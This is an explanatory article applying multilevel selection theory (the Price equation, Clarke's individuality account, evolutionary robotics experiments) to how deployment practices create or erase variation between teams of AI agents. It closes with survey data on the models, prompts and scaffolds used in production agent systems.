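# Deployment practices that create or erase variation between teams of AI agents

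## How selection between groups works and why it needs differences between them

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps toward a task, usually with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Companies often put several agents on the same job as a team. To set up a team, a company starts from a base model, a trained model that a developer supplies to many customers. The company may train the model further for its own purposes, which produces a fine-tune. Around the model it puts a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control flow that let the model act. One part of the scaffold, the orchestrator, divides the work among the agents and combines their results. The team's configuration is everything someone could copy to recreate the team elsewhere: models, fine-tunes, scaffold, orchestrator and stored memory.

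Teams of AI agents differ more when a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, writes its own scaffold, or keeps each team's memory separate. They become more alike when many customers use the same base model, several teams write to one memory, or a vendor takes a configuration that worked well at one customer and installs it at the next. These choices bear on whether selection can act on whole groups as well as on the individuals in them, a question from evolutionary biology. If it acts on teams of agents, the teams that companies keep and copy could come to share traits that help a team survive, even if nobody designed those traits.

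The philosopher Ellen Clarke (2016) recounts in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality* that most biologists in the 1960s held that natural selection acts on individual organisms and not on groups. The question reopened partly because people recognized that organisms are themselves groups. A horse is a collection of cells, and its distant ancestors were single cells that reproduced on their own. Since some groups have clearly become units of selection, the remaining question was which other groups can.

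### Three conditions for selection on teams

Suppose two companies each run a team of four agents that handles insurance claims. After six months, one company shuts its team down. The other renews its team, and the vendor that built it installs the same configuration for ten new customers. There are now eleven teams, the surviving one and ten copies of it. Whether this was selection on teams depends on why the companies acted as they did and on what the ten copies inherited.

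In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour; different forms survive and reproduce at different rates; and fitness (success in surviving and reproducing) is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin thought these principles predicted change at every level of biological organization, which is why biologists have since applied them to groups.

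The variation condition requires that the two insurance teams differed. If both companies ran the same configuration, something else, perhaps a budget cut, caused the shutdown, and the copying did not favour any trait over another.

The difference must also have affected which team was kept. One team might keep its internal notes in Spanish and the other in English. If the language didn't affect the renewal, Spanish notes will still turn up at ten new customers, but only because they were copied along with whatever did affect it.

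Heritability requires that the ten copies resemble the team they came from more than they resemble other teams. Suppose the surviving team succeeded because it had six months of stored notes about one company's claims. If the vendor copies the prompts but not the notes, the new teams lack what made the old one succeed. Group heritability measures this resemblance on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

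In a 1985 passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin made the stronger claim that variation, heredity and differential fitness are both necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith has argued that such general recipes are not both necessary and sufficient. *Pathways to pluralism about biological individuality* (Sterner, 2015) retells one of his cases, in which every parent in a population has the same number of offspring but some breed sooner, and the faster breeders take over. Deployed configurations can differ in the same way, since a vendor may copy one every month and another once a year.

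Selection between teams does not require the teams to be alive. George Price, whose equation comes next, regarded selection as separate from reproduction and heredity, and *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) cites him for the point that selection also applies to collections of inanimate objects.

### The two-level Price equation

Lewontin's conditions are either met or not, and they do not determine what happens when a trait helps the group but harms the member who has it. Biologists analyze such cases with the Price equation, which Price published in 1970 and extended to groups in 1972. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) traces essentially all modern discussion of group selection to that extension and to W. D. Hamilton's development of it.

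In words, the change in the average value of a trait has three parts. One comes from groups: if groups with more of the trait leave more copies, the average rises. Another comes from competition among members of the same group: if members with more of the trait leave fewer copies than their groupmates, the average falls. The last part comes from imperfect copying, when offspring differ systematically from their parents. In symbols, for groups of equal size:

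$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(W_k, Z_k) + \mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}_k(w_{kj}, z_{kj})\right] + \mathrm{E}\left[w_{kj}\,\Delta z_{kj}\right]$$

Here z<sub>kj</sub> is the trait of member j of group k, and w<sub>kj</sub> is that member's fitness, the number of copies it leaves. Z<sub>k</sub> and W<sub>k</sub> are the averages of trait and fitness in group k, w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average trait. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together, and E is an average.

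The between-group term, Cov(W<sub>k</sub>, Z<sub>k</sub>), equals the slope of W<sub>k</sub> on Z<sub>k</sub> times the variance of Z<sub>k</sub>, an identity that *Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat, 2024) uses to rewrite the equation. The slope is the strength of selection on groups, and the variance measures how much the group averages differ. If all groups have the same average, the term is zero, however harshly someone weeds out the weaker groups.

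A worked case shows how much variance it takes. Put sixteen agents in four teams of four. Eight of them have a habit of checking their teammates' work before they start on their own. The habit costs an agent c = 1, because it finishes fewer tasks, and a team in which all four members have it gains b = 3 per member, with a proportionate gain for fewer. Score the trait as 1 for an agent with the habit and 0 for one without. An agent's fitness is then

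w = 1 + b × (team average of the trait) − c × (its own trait).

The numbers are invented, and fitness stands for any rule by which a company makes more copies of agents with better records. Average fitness is 2 however the agents are assigned to teams, so the sixteen agents always leave thirty-two copies. The assignment changes how many of those copies have the habit.

| Agents with the habit in each team | Between-group share of variance | Between-team part | Within-team part | Agents with the habit afterwards |
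|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 75% |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 0.25 | +0.125 | −0.1875 | 46.9% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 37.5% |

The between-group share is the variance of the team averages divided by the total variance of the trait. It runs from 0, when all teams have the same average, to 1, when the members of each team have the same value of the trait. Half of the agents carry the habit in every row, so the total variance is always 0.25.

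The middle row can be checked by counting copies. In a team with three checkers, the team average is 0.75, so each checker has a fitness of 2.25 and the lone non-checker 3.25. In a team with one checker, the checker has a fitness of 0.75 and each non-checker 1.75. The two teams with more checkers leave ten copies each, and the other two leave six each. The six checkers in the better teams leave 13.5 copies in total and the two in the worse teams leave 1.5, so checkers make up 15 of the 32 copies. Their share falls from half to just under half, even though teams with more checkers leave more copies.

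A team's average fitness is 1 + (b − c) times its average trait, so the between-team part of selection is (b − c) times the variance between teams. Teammates receive the same benefit and differ only in whether they lose c, so the within-team part is −c times the variance inside teams. The two parts add up to b times the between-team variance minus c times the total variance. This sum is positive only if the between-team share of the total variance exceeds c/b, which is 1/3 here. A seating of 3, 3, 2 and 0 has a share of 0.375, so the habit rises slightly, from 50% to 51.6%.

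Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, reaches the same balance by weighting the two levels of selection. He writes r for the between-group share, which is also the correlation between members of the same group. Selection between groups gets weight r, and selection inside them gets weight 1 − r. In the example, selection on teams has strength b − c = 2 and selection inside teams has strength c = 1, so the two cancel when 2r = 1 − r, again at one third. Frank also shows that r is equivalent to the relatedness in Hamilton's theory of kin selection, in which a costly act spreads when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) applies the two-level equation to microbes. Cooperators do worse than their neighbours inside every group, so the average level of cooperation drops in each group,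 and only competition between groups can make up the loss.

Random assignment creates some variation between teams. If a company draws teams of n agents at random from a large pool, on average 1/n of the variance lies between teams. For teams of four that share is 0.25, below the one third required for this habit to spread, so the habit would decline. For teams of twenty it is 0.05. Selection between teams can favour a trait of this kind only if something groups similar agents together or copies a team's members from a common source. Moving members between teams reduces the variation by evening out team averages.

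### Counting members or counting whole groups

The example assumed that a company copies agents one at a time and favours those with better records. A vendor that installs a configuration for a new customer instead copies the four agents together, in the same proportions.

Biologists count a group's success in two ways. Multilevel selection 1 counts the individual offspring that the group's members leave, and multilevel selection 2 counts the offspring groups that the group leaves. The two can give opposite results for the same agents. In the earlier seating of 3, 3, 1 and 1, suppose vendors copy whole teams in proportion to their average fitness, which is 2.5 for a team with three checkers and 1.5 for a team with one. The share of agents with the habit then rises from 50% to 56.25%, whereas agent-by-agent copying cut it to 46.9%.

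Competition inside the team has dropped out, because every member of a copied team gets the same number of copies whether it checks its teammates' work or not. What is left is a product:

change in the average trait = (strength of selection on teams) × (variance between teams) × (group heritability).

The strength of selection here is the slope of a team's relative success on its average trait. In the example, the strength is 1, the variance between teams is 0.0625, and the heritability is 1 because copying is perfect. Multiplying the three gives the rise of 6.25 percentage points. If new teams kept only half of their parent's difference from the average, the rise would be 3.1 points. The threshold of one third no longer applies, because the habit spreads at any between-group share above zero as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. With a seating of 2, 2, 2 and 2, selection between teams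 still has no effect because the teams don't differ.

Competition within a group can still affect selection between groups by reducing heritability. *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (Clarke, 2013) explains this with aphids, insects that clone themselves all summer and reproduce sexually once at the end of the season. Suppose every insect in a clone starts the summer with one version of a gene, and by autumn a mutant that outbreeds it makes up 80% of the clone. A biologist who counts whole clones and expects next year's to resemble the spring population will be wrong, because only a fifth of the insects that start them carry the original version. An agent team can drift in the same way between installation and copying if its orchestrator gives more and more of the work to some agents, or if some notes crowd others out of its memory. The vendor then copies the changed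 team.

Selection within groups and selection between groups can also happen at once. In the model of *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021), members of a group replace one another one at a time, while whole groups copy themselves and displace randomly chosen groups. The rate at which a group copies itself can depend on how many cooperators it contains. The relative strength of selection between groups, λ, is how often groups copy themselves times how strongly that rate depends on their make-up, divided by the strength of selection within groups. A vendor that copies configurations without regard to how well they work therefore has λ = 0, even if it copies them every week.

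Bourrat objects to treating the two counts as separate facts. A group consists only of its members, and if groups have a maximum size, the number of groups a lineage leaves in the long run depends on how many members it leaves. A type of member could not take over a population while the groups it makes up die out. He concludes that the two counts are largely a matter of convention, and that they sometimes refer to different environments. The example partly supports him. Under whole-team copying, each agent's fitness equals its team's average, so counting members and counting teams give the same result. The companies' copying rule reversed the result, and that rule also determines which of the two formulas to use. Analyzing a real deployment therefore requires finding out whether people pick individual agents out of a team or copy the whole configuration.

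### Clarke's account of individuals

Clarke applies the same arithmetic to the larger question of which objects count as individuals in evolution. Biologists have at least fifteen competing definitions, and what they count depends on which one they use. For example, a summer's population of cloned aphids counts as one individual if individuals are defined by sexual reproduction, but each aphid counts separately if they are defined by a single-celled stage at the start of life.

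Clarke proposes measuring the proportion of selection that acts between groups. This is the between-group part of the Price equation divided by the sum of the between-group and within-group parts, using absolute values. For the sixteen agents, the proportion is 1 for the seating 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0 for 2, 2, 2, 2. For 3, 3, 1, 1 it is 0.125 ÷ 0.3125, or 0.4, which is higher than the variance share of 0.25 because selection on teams is twice as strong as selection inside them. The habit starts to spread when the proportion passes one half. Some writers Clarke cites give this point special weight because traits that put their bearer at a disadvantage persist only when selection between groups dominates. Clarke prefers a scale without cut-offs.

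Clarke does not define individuality by this number, however. The amount of selection that happens to act in one generation depends on luck, population size and the environment, and it may be zero for a perfectly good organism in a year when all have the same number of young. A definition by past selection avoids this but cannot support predictions. Clarke therefore defines an evolutionary individual by its capacity to respond to selection at its own level, so long as that capacity rests on what she calls individuating mechanisms. These are of two kinds:

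- Policing mechanisms limit selection among an object's parts. Development from a single cell does this by making the cells of a body nearly identical. Honeybee workers do it by eating eggs that other workers lay.
- Demarcation mechanisms increase or maintain an object's capacity to undergo selection against other objects of its kind. Sexual reproduction does this by producing offspring with new combinations of genes. Skins and cell walls keep the variance inside a boundary lower than the variance across it.

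Policing, which suppresses competition within a group, is better known than variation between groups, but Clarke's 2013 paper argues that policing cannot be enough for selection between groups. A human muscle cell has ample policing, so its parts hardly compete. Yet nobody should count muscle cells to understand human evolution, because the cell has lost its own ability to take part in selection. Selection also cannot choose between identical clones, because it acts on differences. Whatever raises the variance between groups is therefore part of their capacity to undergo selection. A vendor could remove every conflict inside its teams by building each from four copies of one agent, but if it sold the same team to everybody, selection would have no differences between teams to act on.

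The 2013 paper also lists what a mechanism can change, following Lewontin's conditions: how much a collection varies, how much the variation affects fitness, and how heritable the variation is. Clarke adds heritable differences that are not genetic. For example, aphids carry bacteria that affect their breeding success and that they pass on to their young, so selection can act on differences between genetically identical insects. The closest equivalent in agent teams is probably stored memory, which can be copied and can make two teams with identical weights behave differently.

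Clarke writes her definition for collections of living parts, but she separates the problem of levels (which tier of a hierarchy selection acts on) from the problem of what makes something alive. Only her treatment of levels carries over to software. She also leaves open whether the mechanisms must lie within the individual or may exist in its surroundings, provided they are stable. If they may exist in its surroundings, a vendor's procedures could supply them. Biologists call this arrangement ecological scaffolding, which is unrelated to an agent's scaffold.

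### When a winning team is only a collection of better agents

The Price equation can show selection on groups where intuitively there is none. In Clarke's example, tall giraffes reach more leaves and leave more offspring. If a biologist lists all the tall giraffes as one group and all the short ones as another, height does not vary within either group, so the equation counts all of the selection as between groups, even though the groups exist only as lists.

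The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose the trait is a better fine-tune that lets an agent finish one more task but does nothing for its teammates, so that an agent's fitness is 1 plus its own trait. If the eight better agents are split across the four teams as 4, 4, 0, 0, the between-team part of the equation is 0.25 and the within-team part is zero. If they are split as 2, 2, 2, 2, the between-team part is zero and the within-team part is 0.25. Either way, the share of better agents rises from 50% to 66.7%, because no agent's success depends on its teammates. In the earlier example, the split decided whether the habit spread or declined. A buyer who compares teams and keeps the best may therefore be buying good agents that would have done as well in any team.

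Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson proposed that a set of organisms is a group only if its members affect one another's fitness. Clarke finds this too loose, because interaction comes in degrees and wandering giraffes may affect one neighbour today and another tomorrow without forming a group. She counts a link between group traits and group success as selection on groups only when individuating mechanisms maintain it. If a hormone kept tall and short giraffes together, so that the tall ones could not escape the disadvantage of being with the short ones, she would accept that selection acts on the herds. The members need not influence one another directly, because a policing mechanism can be a common cause of how they all fare.

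For some agent teams, Clarke's condition settles fairly clearly where selection acts. If a customer can move the best agent from one team to another, success attaches to the agent. If vendors only ever install and withdraw whole teams, the members succeed or fail together, and selection acts between teams. But the condition would also be met by a team whose four members are merely good on their own, because it identifies the level at which selection acts without showing whether the winning trait has anything to do with working together. Finding that out would require moving the agents between teams and seeing whether the success moves with them. Another statistical method, contextual analysis, avoids the giraffe problem by separating the effect of an individual's own trait from that of its group, but Clarke notes that it can indicate group selection even where groups do not differ.

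Sterner raises a harder objection to the 2013 version of the account. Clarke's definition relies only on effects, which do not settle what belongs to the group. Sterner imagines a clump of genetically identical cells with a heritable parasite living among them. If the parasite counts as a member, the clump contains two competing types and has low individuality, but if it counts as part of the environment, the clump is nearly uniform and has high individuality. When there are many mechanisms, each may pick out a different set of parts, and the number of possible groupings soon becomes unmanageable. Sterner adds that some mechanisms matter chiefly because they make other mechanisms act on the same set of parts, and that neither policing nor demarcation captures this.

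The objection has force for agent teams. Three teams may write to one memory, or a vendor may run a single reviewing agent for all of its customers, and it is unclear whether either belongs to any of the teams. Clarke's 2016 paper discusses a similar case, the bacteria in the human gut, and counts a part as belonging if at least one mechanism gives it some capacity to be selected along with the rest. This permissive test accepts overlapping groups and does not choose among them. The problem is easier to get around in software than in animals, because people decide what to copy and there is usually a record of the copying. For the trait in question, whatever a vendor copies together can be treated as the group, and a memory that stays behind when the team moves is then part of the team's surroundings.

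### Four questions for each case

The product that governs whole-team copying is zero if any of its factors is zero, and very small if all of them are small. Each way of deploying agents therefore needs checking on every factor separately.

- What differs between the teams? The difference may lie in weights, prompts, tools, memory or the mix of agents, and two teams with different names and customers may differ in none of these.
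- Does the difference lie between teams or inside them? Four unlike agents in every team, in the same mixture each time, give plenty of variance and a between-group share of zero.
- Does the difference affect which teams somebody keeps or copies? A measured gap in performance counts only if buyers or vendors act on it, and a gap that follows the agents wherever they go may have nothing to do with the team.
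- Does the difference survive copying? It has to be in the part of the configuration that the vendor transfers, and it has to last in the new team at least until the next round of copying, which itself reduces the variance if the same winner goes to everyone.

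## Simulated robot teams made of clones or of mixtures

Evolutionary roboticists study team composition in simulations, where a program can copy and breed robot controllers for hundreds of generations. Most early work bred teams of clones and selected whole teams, and few researchers explained why they selected teams rather than individuals. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) varied whether a team's members were clones or unrelated, and whether the program chose parents by individual score or by team score.

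### The foraging experiment

Ten small robots moved around a square arena 50 cm across and pushed tokens towards its one white wall. One robot could push a small token, but pushing a large one took at least two robots lined up with each other. A neural network with 32 connection weights turned each robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds. Each robot's genome, a string of 256 bits, encoded the weights.

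| Task | Tokens in the arena | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Individual foraging | 6 small | 1 to the robot that delivers the token |
| Cooperative foraging | 4 large | 1 per token to every team member, whether or not it helped |
| Altruistic cooperative foraging | 6 small, 4 large | Small tokens as in individual foraging, large tokens as in cooperative foraging |

In the altruistic task, a robot that ignores the large tokens still receives a point for each one its teammates deliver, and it has more time to collect small tokens. Helping therefore puts a robot at a disadvantage relative to its teammates, as the checking habit does in the sixteen-agent example.

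Each population had 100 teams of ten. To make a clone team, the program produced one genome and copied it into all ten robots. For a mixed team, it produced ten genomes separately. Under individual selection, a robot's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its own score. Under team selection, the program picked teams in proportion to their members' total score and, if the teams were mixed, drew a random member of each chosen team as a parent. Mutation then flipped about one bit in twenty, and the new teams replaced all the old ones. Each of the twelve combinations of task, composition and selection had 20 runs of 300 generations.

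### Which teams scored best

In individual foraging, mixed teams under individual selection came close to the maximum score and beat the clone teams. They had an advantage because a population of mixed teams contained 1,000 different genomes and a population of clone teams only 100. When the researchers equalized the number of genomes and the number of trials per genome, the gap disappeared. Mixed teams under team selection did worst in both versions of the experiment, because the program often passed over good foragers in poor teams and kept poor foragers in good ones.

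Clone teams did better than mixed teams at cooperative foraging, with best scores up to 70% higher. Mixed teams struggled partly because robots that had not helped earned the same points as robots that had. The researchers therefore reran the task with equal numbers of genomes and gave five points to each of the two robots that moved a token. Individual selection now worked better than team selection for mixed teams, but clone teams stayed ahead. The researchers suggest that a robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine different partners, which change every generation, while a clone only has to coordinate with its own kind. They did not test this explanation separately.

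Clone teams also scored highest on the altruistic task. Mixed teams had similar total scores under individual and team selection, but under individual selection they collected most of the small tokens and very few large ones. Clone teams, and mixed teams under team selection, collected a higher proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones.

To test whether this happened because robots lost out by helping their teammates, the researchers took mixed teams under individual selection and at first gave the points for a large token only to the robots that moved it. After 300 generations these teams mostly collected large tokens. The researchers then went back to giving every member a point, and by generation 500 the teams were collecting more small tokens than large ones. Robots that went for small tokens outscored their teammates and left more offspring, even though team scores dropped.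 Some large tokens still reached the wall, which the researchers attributed to controllers too simple to tell the two sizes apart reliably.

### How the between-group share explains the results

In clone teams, all inherited variation lies between teams. A robot can outscore its teammates, but they all carry the same genome, so its success does not spread one genome at the expense of another within the team. For the same reason, it made no difference in any task whether the program chose clones by individual or team score. The result was the same when only the best 30% of the population reproduced.

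In randomly assembled teams of ten, only about a tenth of the variance lies between teams. A rough calculation shows why that was too little for helping to spread under individual selection in the altruistic task. Suppose helping with a large token takes a robot as long as delivering a small one. Two helpers earn a point for each member, so each helper adds half a point to every member's score and gives up one point of its own. In the earlier formula, b = 5 (half a point for each of ten members) and c = 1, so helping spreads under individual selection only if more than a fifth of the variance lies between teams. That threshold does not apply under team selection, so helping can spread when the share is a tenth, but only slowly.

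The breeding procedure also handicapped mixed teams under team selection. The program chose parents separately for each member of a new team, so the ten members usually descended from many different old teams. A team could succeed through a good combination of robots, but no new team inherited that combination. A vendor that copies a whole mixed team does pass the combination on. Waibel and colleagues did not test that arrangement, so their poor results for mixed teams under team selection are weak evidence about such vendors.

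### Teams that are partly clones

The 2009 experiment covered only the two extremes. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested intermediate levels of relatedness with 200 groups of eight robots over 500 generations. A robot that delivered a food item could keep its value, c, or give it up so that the other seven robots shared a benefit b. The researchers used cloning to set the relatedness within groups, which is the chance that a robot's randomly chosen groupmate is its clone. A group with three copies of one robot, three of a second and two of a third has a relatedness of about 0.25. A group with six copies of one robot and two single robots has a relatedness of about 0.54.

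They tried five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), and ran 20 populations for each combination. Sharing became common when relatedness exceeded c/b and was rare when it was lower. When the two were equal, the level of sharing drifted around its starting value of one half. Hamilton's rule, which predicts this threshold, is usually derived by assuming that mutations have small effects. The rule held here even though more than 40% of test mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter.

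*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports the same contrast in a separate simulation of robot pairs. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help in all ten runs, while robots with random partners evolved to help less often than expected by chance.

### Where mixed teams do better

The researchers point out that none of the tasks in the 2009 experiment rewarded specialization. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) works out mathematically when a team of specialists can beat a uniform team. Each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One function combines the agents' efforts on a task into a task score, and another combines the task scores into the team's reward.

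Suppose three agents each have one unit of effort to divide among three tasks. Each task's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the average of the task scores. If all agents must divide their effort in the same way, the team can earn at most 1/3. Three specialists who each put all their effort into a different task earn 1, a gain of 2/3. If a task's score is the average effort instead, specialists gain nothing, because a third of a unit from each of three agents counts the same as one unit from a single agent. In general, specialists can gain when concentrated effort on a task scores higher than the same total spread evenly across agents.

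Mixed groups also did better in a simulation of insect colonies. Tarapore, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *Task-dependent influence of genetic architecture and mating frequency on division of labour*, simulated 500 colonies, each with one queen and 1,000 workers. Workers had to keep the colony's stock of one item between 140 and 160 and collect as much as possible of another, which counted only while the stock was within those limits. Each worker inherited thresholds for how great the need for a job had to be before it started work. Queens that mated with more males had workers with more varied thresholds. After 100 generations of selection among colonies, more matings had improved performance under every genetic set-up, although each additional mating helped less. Mean scores ranged from 1,202 with one mating to 3,935 with ten, but those two conditions also differed in how many genes controlled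 the thresholds. Because the workers were sterile, differences among them could make the colony more efficient without making them compete to reproduce.

Mixed teams of language-model agents do better mostly because their members' errors don't coincide. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested teams built from three open models with seven or eight billion weights each. Two different agents matched or beat sixteen identical ones, because copies of one agent tend to give the same answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits a curve to results from debate teams of three to thirty agents to estimate the limit that effective team size approaches as a team grows. On hard multiple-choice questions, the limit was about 1.2 agents for teams from one model family and 1.9 for those that mixed three.

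Mixing models does not always help. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) contrasts an experiment in which mixed models beat every individual model with a later one in which copies of one model consistently beat the mixtures. It attributes the difference to how well a team chooses among its members' answers, and finds that diversity hurts when the quality of that choice is below a certain level. A buyer who judges teams by results may therefore prefer mixed teams, clone teams or neither, depending on how well the orchestrator chooses.

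### Clones of an agent that evolved alone

In the experiments described so far, a robot's score depended on how it did in a team. Takata, Maruyama and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization*, selected agents by how they performed alone and only afterwards measured how their clones did together. Each agent had a neural network with 82 weights and learned over 2,000 generations to follow a trail of pheromone, a chemical signal, to its strongest point. Every ten generations, the researchers put 1,024 identical copies of the best agent in one field, where each copy laid pheromone that the others could follow. The group's score was the average amount of pheromone its members collected.

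In the run described in detail, how well agents performed alone levelled off early. The group's score peaked around generation 500, when the clones gathered in stationary clusters, and later fell back to about its level at generation 100. The later clones collected less and formed larger clusters that kept moving. Not all of the other nine runs followed this curve. Across all ten, once agents performed well enough alone, their groups' scores varied widely.

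The researchers attribute the result to drift in the networks' weights. Many different networks follow a trail equally well alone, so selecting agents on solo performance did not favor any among them, and random changes that affected only groups accumulated. The abstract's second explanation, that the link between the agents' sensors and their movements weakened, fits the results poorly. That link was weakest when the group's score peaked, and across the ten runs a weaker link mostly went with higher group scores. The researchers did not test either explanation separately.

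Agents with equal individual scores can form teams with unequal scores, which is the important result for selection between teams. Clone teams from different generations would differ in ways that affect their success and are preserved by copying, but testing single agents would not reveal these differences. The researchers never selected among the groups, so they did not show that such selection would have stopped the decline.

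### Groups that share part of their controller

In *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026) built groups whose members were related but not clones. Members shared most kinds of controller parameter and a small network that shaped how offspring differed from their parents, but each agent had its own connection matrix, which changed at birth. Within a group, an agent reproduced after keeping its resources above a threshold for long enough, and died if they stayed too low or it grew old.

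Agents could gain resources by grazing, which rewarded moving more slowly than average, or by exchange, in which resources flowed from the richer to the poorer of two overlapping agents. Moving used up resources. A group's score was the total its members grazed minus what they used, plus a small bonus for the ages of living members. Exchange did not count toward the score, because it only moves resources between agents.

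In each of 2,000 generations, the researchers scored 50 groups. An algorithm then shifted its estimate of good shared parameters towards those of the best-scoring groups and drew 50 new sets from the updated estimate. No group was the parent of any other, and the agents' individual matrices did not carry over, because each new group began with random ones. Selection between groups therefore acted only on the shared parameters. In an agent team, these would correspond to the base model and scaffold, and the individual matrices to whatever each agent learns in use that the vendor does not copy.

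The researchers sorted agents into three roles: grazing, exchange, and "suboptimal" for agents that lost more to movement than they gained from either source. Agents switched roles during their lives, but the proportions in a mature group stayed roughly constant. Exchange increased over the generations even though it did not count toward the group score. Replacing the learned mutation network with random noise lowered performance slightly. Selection between groups acted on the shared parameters, and replacing those with random ones removed nearly all of the performance.

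### What carries over to language-model agents

A company can easily make a clone team by starting any number of language-model agents from one configuration. Until their memories or instructions diverge, the agents have no inherited differences for competition within the team to act on. If a company instead copies individual agents from mixed teams and credits each with its team's results as well as its own, it recreates the conditions under which helping collapsed in the altruistic task.

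However, cloning only moves existing variation to the level of teams. The 100 clone teams of Waibel and colleagues differed because each came from a different genome. Companies that all clone the same configuration lack this source of variation.

Language-model clones may also behave less alike than robot clones. Amir and colleagues found that separate controllers lost their advantage as the agents' observations became richer, because agents with identical controllers could then take different roles. Language-model agents receive long and varied inputs, so copies of one model can probably divide up work without any built-in differences.

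The numerical results do not transfer to companies' teams of AI agents. The robots had 32 or 33 weights, and the researchers set the scoring rule, the mutation rate and the moment at which each generation replaced the last. Companies change configurations deliberately, judge them on noisy records and keep old teams running beside new ones. They also copy configurations far fewer times than these simulations, which ran for hundreds of generations.

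## What deployed agent systems share and where they differ

Unlike the simulated robots, companies' agent teams have no genomes, so their differences come mainly from the choices people make in building them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe these choices for systems that already have real users in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the developers of 20 systems and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results use the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

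The sample isn't representative. The researchers began with their own contacts at large technology companies and worked outwards, and they advertised the survey at practitioner events, in an online course and on social media. Most of the interviewed developers work in the Americas, and 15 of the 20 systems come from late-stage or mature organizations. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

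The percentages also have different denominators. Respondents could skip any question, so some survey figures come from fewer than thirty answers. Other figures come from the interviews. The study's headline figure, that 70% of systems run on models without further training, refers to 14 of the 20 interviewed cases.

| Layer | Interviewed cases (20) | Survey of deployed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 use closed models, and 10 name Claude or GPT | 59% use more than one model (22 answers) |
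| Weights | 14 use models without further training | No figure |
| Prompts | 1 has tried automated prompt optimization | 79% write prompts by hand, with or without a model's help (53 answers) |
| Scaffold | 17 build their own | 61% use a third-party framework (29 answers) |

The study counts systems, some of which are single agents, so its results apply more to the parts companies use to build teams than to teams themselves.

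### Base models and weights

Ten interviewees named the models they used, which were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, all among the strongest available at the time. Seven more developers used closed models but didn't say which. The remaining three chose open models, whose weights anyone can download, because closed ones cost too much at high volume or because regulations prevented them from sending data outside the company. Developers generally tried the most powerful models they could get and kept the one that worked best on their task. They could afford these models because running them cost little compared with the time they saved doctors or senior engineers. If developers all choose this way from the same short list, many will probably end up with the same model.

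*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar concentration among general-purpose products. It documents 30 agents that were available to the public on 31 December 2025, using public information and some correspondence with developers. It covers only agents with a large public following or a prominent or highly valued developer, and it excludes internal tools and agents built for a single domain. Most of the 30 rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Staufer and colleagues write "nearly all", but they also note that Chinese developers run their own models, and five of the agents come from companies incorporated in China. Nine agents let the user choose a model from several providers, so two customers of the same product can run different models.

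Developers rarely train models further. Five of the interviewed cases used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of the desired output, and one used reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores. Of the five that used supervised fine-tuning, two did so routinely and three did so only for business clients who had suitable data and would gain enough to justify the expense. Four of the five combined the fine-tuned model with off-the-shelf ones.

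Interviewees avoided training because it takes a lot of work and ties them to one version of a model. When the provider releases a new version, the company has to repeat the training or stay with the old one, whereas it can try an existing prompt on the new model the same day. Two developers said the base model already did what they needed. Speed was one reason to train anyway. In three of the four cases with a firm limit on response time, developers had adapted a model's weights.

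### Prompts, scaffolds and data

The 79% figure for prompts combines the 34% of respondents who wrote fixed prompts by hand and the 45% who drafted them by hand with a language model's help. Another 9% used software that searches for better prompts automatically. Pan and colleagues did not compare the prompts, so these figures don't show how much the prompts differ. Two developers writing separately will probably produce different prompts, though drafting with the same model may make them more alike.

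About half of the deployed systems had prompts under 500 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), and 12% had prompts of more than 10,000. According to the interviews, prompts grow long as developers add exceptions, company policies and domain instructions. An insurer's prompt that has grown for a year is likely to contain a lot that no other company's prompt does.

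Use of frameworks, the ready-made software libraries for building scaffolds, differed between the interviews and the survey. In 17 of the 20 interview cases, developers called the model directly from their own code, while about 61% of survey respondents used a framework, most often LangChain or LangGraph. Two interviewed groups had started with a framework and dropped it before full deployment, which suggests that developers move to their own code as systems mature. The two samples also consisted of different people, and so few respondents answered the framework question that the gap may be partly due to chance.

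Interviewees gave three reasons for writing their own scaffolds. Frameworks could not easily connect to their company's internal systems and data. The basic loop, in which a model acts, reads the result and acts again, is simple enough to write without a framework. Some companies' security rules prohibited outside libraries. One vendor built its own orchestration layer because its customers' computer systems varied so much.

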